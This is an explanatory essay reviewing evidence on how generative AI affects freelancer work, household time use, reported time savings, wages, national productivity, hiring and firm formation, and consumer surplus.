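When a small firm uses ChatGPT to write its brochure, the money it saves may be money a freelancer would have earned. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied a large online marketplace for freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, people in the most affected occupations, such as writing, got fewer jobs and earned less than other freelancers. Image generators had a similar effect on design work. A strong record with past clients did not protect freelancers from these losses.

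In a later paper, *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff and colleagues report that clients posted fewer jobs in writing and translation but more in machine learning and chatbot development. Translators can't easily move into those fields, so the new jobs don't make up for the work they lose.

Lost fees also understate how much people use AI for this kind of work, because some users would never have hired anyone. A café owner who would otherwise have had no brochure can make one with AI without taking work from a freelancer.

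### More leisure at home

*The Household Impact of Generative AI*, by Blank, Schubert and Zhang, offers the most direct evidence on whether people use the time they save to make things or to consume them. The researchers could not simply compare ChatGPT users with everyone else, because someone who has just lost her job may start using ChatGPT for job applications and also spend more time online, without one causing the other.

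They instead used browsing from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to measure the share of each household's time online spent on sites that a chatbot could replace. Households with a larger share were more likely to take up ChatGPT later, and their habits in 2021 can't be the result of a job loss in 2024. The researchers then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in 42,886 households, allowing for differences in age, income and region.

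Households with scores one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing also grew about 4% more, while their time on productive sites did not change measurably.

If ChatGPT caused that entire difference, the few extra users must account for all of it. On that assumption, the researchers estimate that taking up ChatGPT multiplied a household's leisure browsing by about 4.5, with a margin of error from roughly 1.1 to 18. If the scores were related to leisure browsing for any other reason, even slightly, the method would multiply the resulting error about fortyfold. Households with high and low scores had followed similar trends in the year before ChatGPT's release, which makes the direction of the result more believable than its size.

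Among adopters, the share of browsing time spent on games rose by about 10 percentage points, while search fell by 18 and news by 4. In the half-hours when people used ChatGPT, about 80% of their browsing was on productive sites, so they did not mainly use ChatGPT itself for fun. Course websites, the design tool Canva and job boards were unusually common in those half-hours.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks faster and so freed time for leisure. That explanation fit the November 2025 version of their study, in which productive activity fell. In the current version, productive activity stays the same, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something the records don't cover, such as watching television, using a phone or seeing friends.

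Households may still have got more done. The researchers estimate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. If so, the same hours would yield about twice as much. But browsing records don't show what anyone produced, and the estimate comes from a model of how households divide their time.

The study's "productive" category also includes a lot of consumption. Google counts as productive even when someone is looking for cat videos, as UCLA Anderson Review points out. Instagram counts as leisure and YouTube as mixed. A student reading about volcanoes and a parent designing a party invitation on Canva both count as productive.

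On balance the study favours the sceptics, because the records show no sign that people spent more time making things on their home computers, though they may have made more in the same time. The data stop at the end of 2024, when only 16% of these households had used ChatGPT and coding agents were not yet common.

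## Whether wide access shows in pay, productivity and consumer benefit

Households that started using ChatGPT seem to have spent the time it saved them on leisure. At work, an employer can turn a saved hour into more output, so if wide access has made people more productive, it should eventually raise pay, profits or national output. But much of the saved time may not lead to more output.

Suppose a country has 1,000 workers who each work 40 hours a week.

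| Step | Hours a week | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| All work | 40,000 | 100% |
| 400 workers use AI and each save 5% of their time | 800 | 2% |
| A quarter of that time becomes rest | 600 left | 1.5% |
| A third of what remains goes on work that output statistics miss | 400 left | 1% |

These workers could truthfully report that AI saves 2% of all hours, while measured output rises by only 1%. Output per hour also depends on how workers rest. It doesn't rise if a worker rests at her desk, because her employer still records the hour, but it does if she goes home early and her employer pays for fewer hours, even though she has made nothing extra.

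### The hours workers say they save

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey American workers aged 18 to 64 every quarter. They ask those who used AI for their job in the past week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. The rows below come from the FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?*, except the last, which comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a FRED data series kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

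| | Start of the series, around late 2024 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The real figures for 2026 are close to those in the example. If AI users work average hours, they save about 5.5% of their time (2.2 divided by 39.2). *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported 5.4%. Nearly all the growth in total time saved has therefore come from more people using AI rather than from bigger savings per user, even though the models have improved greatly. Newer users may have less use for AI than the early ones did.

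The survey could also understate the largest time savings, because its top answer is "more than 4" hours. A worker whose agent did a 20-hour job would give the same answer as one who saved five hours.

Work done with AI took up 6.3% of hours and would have taken about 8.5% without it, so workers report saving roughly a quarter of their time on those tasks. This is less than the 40% that Noy and Zhang measured for short writing tasks, and believable for ordinary jobs. But the figure depends on workers' own estimates, and such estimates were badly wrong in METR's first trial.

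The question also assumes that people would have done the same work anyway. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in 2025, they said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. If a marketing assistant uses AI to build a small program that she would never have spent the ten hours needed to write by hand, she has created something new but hasn't saved ten hours. The program may be worth much less to her employer than ten hours of her pay.

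### Danish pay and hours have barely moved

The best evidence on whether saved time affects pay comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including software developers, journalists, teachers and office clerks. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 responded each time. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings and hours.

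They then compared how earnings and hours changed for chatbot users and similar workers who didn't use them. Two years after ChatGPT's release they found no difference, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or who reported large productivity gains.

A limit of 2% is fairly strict. If AI made users 5% more productive and employers passed half of that on in pay, earnings would have risen by 2.5%, and the study would have detected the increase. If employers passed on only a fifth, earnings would have risen by 1%, which the study could have missed.

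Users may have produced more despite this result. Employers could have kept the gain as profit or passed it on to customers through lower prices. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check this because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022. Their pay records stop in December 2024, before coding agents spread, so a newer study might find a larger effect.

Among workers who used AI, 85% said they had moved saved time to other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the task AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. These are shares of people, so they don't show how many hours went to each use. People may also hesitate to say in a survey that they use saved time to rest.

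Some of the new work exists only because of AI. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, but 35% involved checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules. Many teachers described new work detecting homework written by AI, so the time a pupil saves by cheating can add to a teacher's workload. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% still had new AI-related work, mostly monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI.

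Chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation. Those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average. This is one encouraging sign for people who hope AI will open up new skills, though ambitious people may be more likely both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job.

### Are young workers losing out?

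Humlum and Vestergaard cite research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of early-career American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen sharply since 2022. The same decline appeared in Denmark, but Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers' jobs any more than other workplaces.

That is good evidence against the simplest explanation, in which a firm adopts chatbots and then needs fewer juniors. It can't rule out effects that spread between firms. If a bank uses AI to write its own brochures and stops hiring a marketing agency, the job is lost at the agency, which may not use AI.

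American data are also mixed. In March 2026, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, but found suggestive evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in those occupations. Slower hiring doesn't necessarily raise unemployment, since a graduate who can't get a first job in marketing may take one in a shop instead.

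### What national productivity can and can't show

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years, so productivity did not obviously jump as AI spread.

The time savings that workers report probably wouldn't cause a noticeable jump in productivity. The 2.2% of hours saved is the total effect of AI so far, not a yearly gain. It was already 1.8% in spring 2025, so even if every saved hour became output, AI would have added only about 0.4 percentage points over the following year. That is less than a fifth of the growth in output per hour, and too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

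Newer figures show how large those ups and downs are. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 4.9%, or about 1.2% in three months, according to the bureau's December release. The yearly figure of 2.1% dates from November and may change too. A single strong quarter is weak evidence of an AI boom, because output per hour also depends on demand, new equipment and which workers firms keep.

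The measure leaves out some of AI's effects. It covers only businesses outside farming, so it doesn't count state school teachers planning lessons in half the time, or anything people make at home.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use, is even less informative about what AI users make. Part of recent American growth came from building data centres. Building one adds to GDP regardless of how much it is later used, although the imported chips inside it do not count. GDP could therefore grow quickly for a year or two because of AI even if no user wrote a better report or built an app.

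### What firms report

Companies that use AI heavily may show what will happen at others. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic researchers carried out 66 interviews at 58 American firms that use Claude. They heard of few layoffs but a good deal of reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles around AI. This agrees with the earlier trial in which start-ups did better after seeing how other firms had reorganised their work.

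Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that two thirds of the firms had reduced hiring because of AI, nine had cut back on outside suppliers, and only two had abolished jobs and dismissed people.

| Main benefit, where a use of AI had a clear one | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| More output for the firm | 55% |
| Lower costs | 19% |
| A direct benefit to employees | 7% |
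| More rest for employees | 1% |

The last figure is probably too low, because managers can't report rest that their staff hide from them. One executive found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs.

Some of the stories are what the hopeful view predicts. A former airport operations manager built software for tracking vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, with no programming experience, built a program to monitor filtration. People who built such tools sometimes learned only from Claude that they were using Python. But a large law firm's head of operations dropped a plan to build a recruitment dashboard after working out what it would cost.

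AI can also move work from one person to another. Staff at one firm complained of "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that a heavy user sends to the IT team. The sender saves an hour and would report that in a survey, while several colleagues each lose a quarter of an hour trying to work out what the message means.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose firms for variety, not to represent the economy. All the firms were paying Anthropic, so those that had tried Claude and given up were less likely to appear. Faisal also reports that the cuts were affecting contractors first, especially those abroad. American employment figures would miss those losses.

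Humlum and Vestergaard cite broader surveys by Yotzov and others in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, where firms had widely adopted AI but saw little effect on their employment or productivity.

### Inside an AI company

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied a company where nearly everyone uses AI agents. As agents spread, Anthropic produced more code per person, made more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The researchers also tracked individual employees and found that their output rose as they took up new tools, which rules out the explanation that the most productive people were just the keenest users.

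It doesn't rule out other changes as the cause. Anthropic's sales would probably have grown even if its sales staff had never used Claude, because demand for its products was rising fast. People may also take up a new tool when they are unusually busy.

In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that software engineers' commits (batches of changes saved to a project) rose fivefold in six months. Commit counts don't measure the value of the code, and some of the rise could come from engineers splitting the same work into smaller batches.

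Making things has become so easy at the company that reading and deciding take up more of its staff's time. In sessions with Claude, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person to respond. The share of sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and the typical employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before, partly because the company had grown. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

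Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, which fits the fear that AI eliminates entry-level jobs. But Anthropic can choose from many experienced applicants, so its hiring may not reflect hiring at an ordinary software firm.

Anthropic employees wrote both studies, and Anthropic sells the product they examined. The company benefits if other businesses believe that agents multiply output and that businesses need to reorganise around them. The researchers also published awkward findings, such as the fall in junior hiring and the time people spend supervising agents, which makes it less likely that they hid bad results. The bigger problem is that an AI company is about the most favourable place to look for gains from AI.

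### New businesses

A surge of new businesses would be some of the best evidence that people use AI to carry out their own ideas. The studies of entrepreneurship mentioned earlier link AI to more new firms, especially those with a single founder. Huxiu reports that one start-up in Anthropic's interviews said it would need four times as many employees without AI, so some people can probably now start a firm with much less money.

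It is hard to say how much of any increase in business applications is due to AI. Applications in the United States jumped in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so comparing today's number with 2019's would credit AI with a rise that began during the pandemic. An application also doesn't always lead to a working business.

New one-person firms are especially ambiguous evidence. A copywriter who loses her job and registers as a freelancer counts as a new business, although she does the same work, perhaps for less money. A better test would compare trades in which chatbots help a lot, such as web design, with trades in which they help less, such as plumbing, before and after ChatGPT's release. It would also track whether the new firms found customers over the next few years. Without this comparison, a rise in registrations is only weak support for the hopeful view.

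### What people would want in return for giving AI up

GDP counts goods and services roughly at the price people pay, so a free answer from a chatbot adds almost nothing to it. AI can even lower GDP. If a couple design their wedding invitations with a free chatbot instead of paying a designer $300, they still have their invitations, but GDP falls by $300 unless they spend the money on something else.

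Consumer surplus, which Reimers and Waldfogel estimated for e-books, includes benefits that people don't pay for. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random.

The share who refuse falls as the offer rises. Let *K*(*p*) be the share of users who would rather keep AI than accept *p* dollars. The average value is the area under that curve:

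average value = ∫ *K*(*p*) d*p*, from *p* = 0 to *p* = 500

The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers to calculate the area. They then multiplied the average by the number of adult users and by 12 months.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | about $3.40 | about $11.40 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
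| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen puts the total at $183 billion by July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth since then came from new users. For comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on these tools in 2025.

An earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024 received a lot of attention. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes it from a newspaper article by Collis and Brynjolfsson. Slides by Collis show the calculation, which multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months. But $98 is also the average valuation from July 2025, so the estimate may have combined 2024 user numbers with 2025 valuations. A small survey in December 2024 found a median value of 52 cents a month.

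Users valued a month of AI at $124.50 on average, but half would give it up for about $11. The average is much higher partly because 12% of respondents turned down even $500. Each of them counts as $500, so together they contribute $60 to the average, or nearly half. If everyone valued AI at the median, the total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion.

The total therefore depends heavily on a few people's answers to a hypothetical question. If a quarter of those who refused $500 did so because they distrusted the offer or weren't paying attention, and would really have accepted almost nothing, the average would fall by $15 and the total by about $21 billion. The total could also be too low, because the method caps each person's value at $500 a month, and a programmer who relies on AI for her living might want far more.

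The participants, like Newton's students, came from Prolific, and people who do online tasks for money may use AI more than most. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the amount people demand is the right measure for something they already have, but using it produces a larger total.

Some of this value also overlaps with the value of output. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, and those who did valued it more. If AI helps a self-employed translator earn more, the same benefit could appear both in GDP and in the amount she would want to be paid to give up AI, so adding the surplus to the growth in output would count it twice.

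The method also leaves out harm to other people, such as freelancers who lose clients, and harm that users don't notice. The Turkish pupils who copied answers from a chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less. A student who has ChatGPT write her essays might refuse $200 to go without it in May, and the method would count her refusal as a benefit. In the trial that blocked AI assistants, losing them for two weeks did not measurably worsen people's mood. The amount people would demand to give up a chatbot may therefore overstate how much it improves their lives.

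Even a much smaller total would be a large benefit from tools that most people use for free, and much of it seems to come from consumption. Looking for information was the most common use, reported by 83% of respondents. People who used AI to look for information, get practical guidance or express their feelings valued it more than otherwise similar users did. So did those who used it for technical help, which includes coding. Using it for writing or for making images and other media made no significant difference to how much people valued it.

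These comparisons don't show what each use is worth, since the same person often has several. But they count against judging wide access only by how much people create. Someone who asks a free chatbot whether he can take two medicines together creates nothing and adds nothing to output per hour, but a reliable answer could be worth more to him than any picture or poem the chatbot could make.
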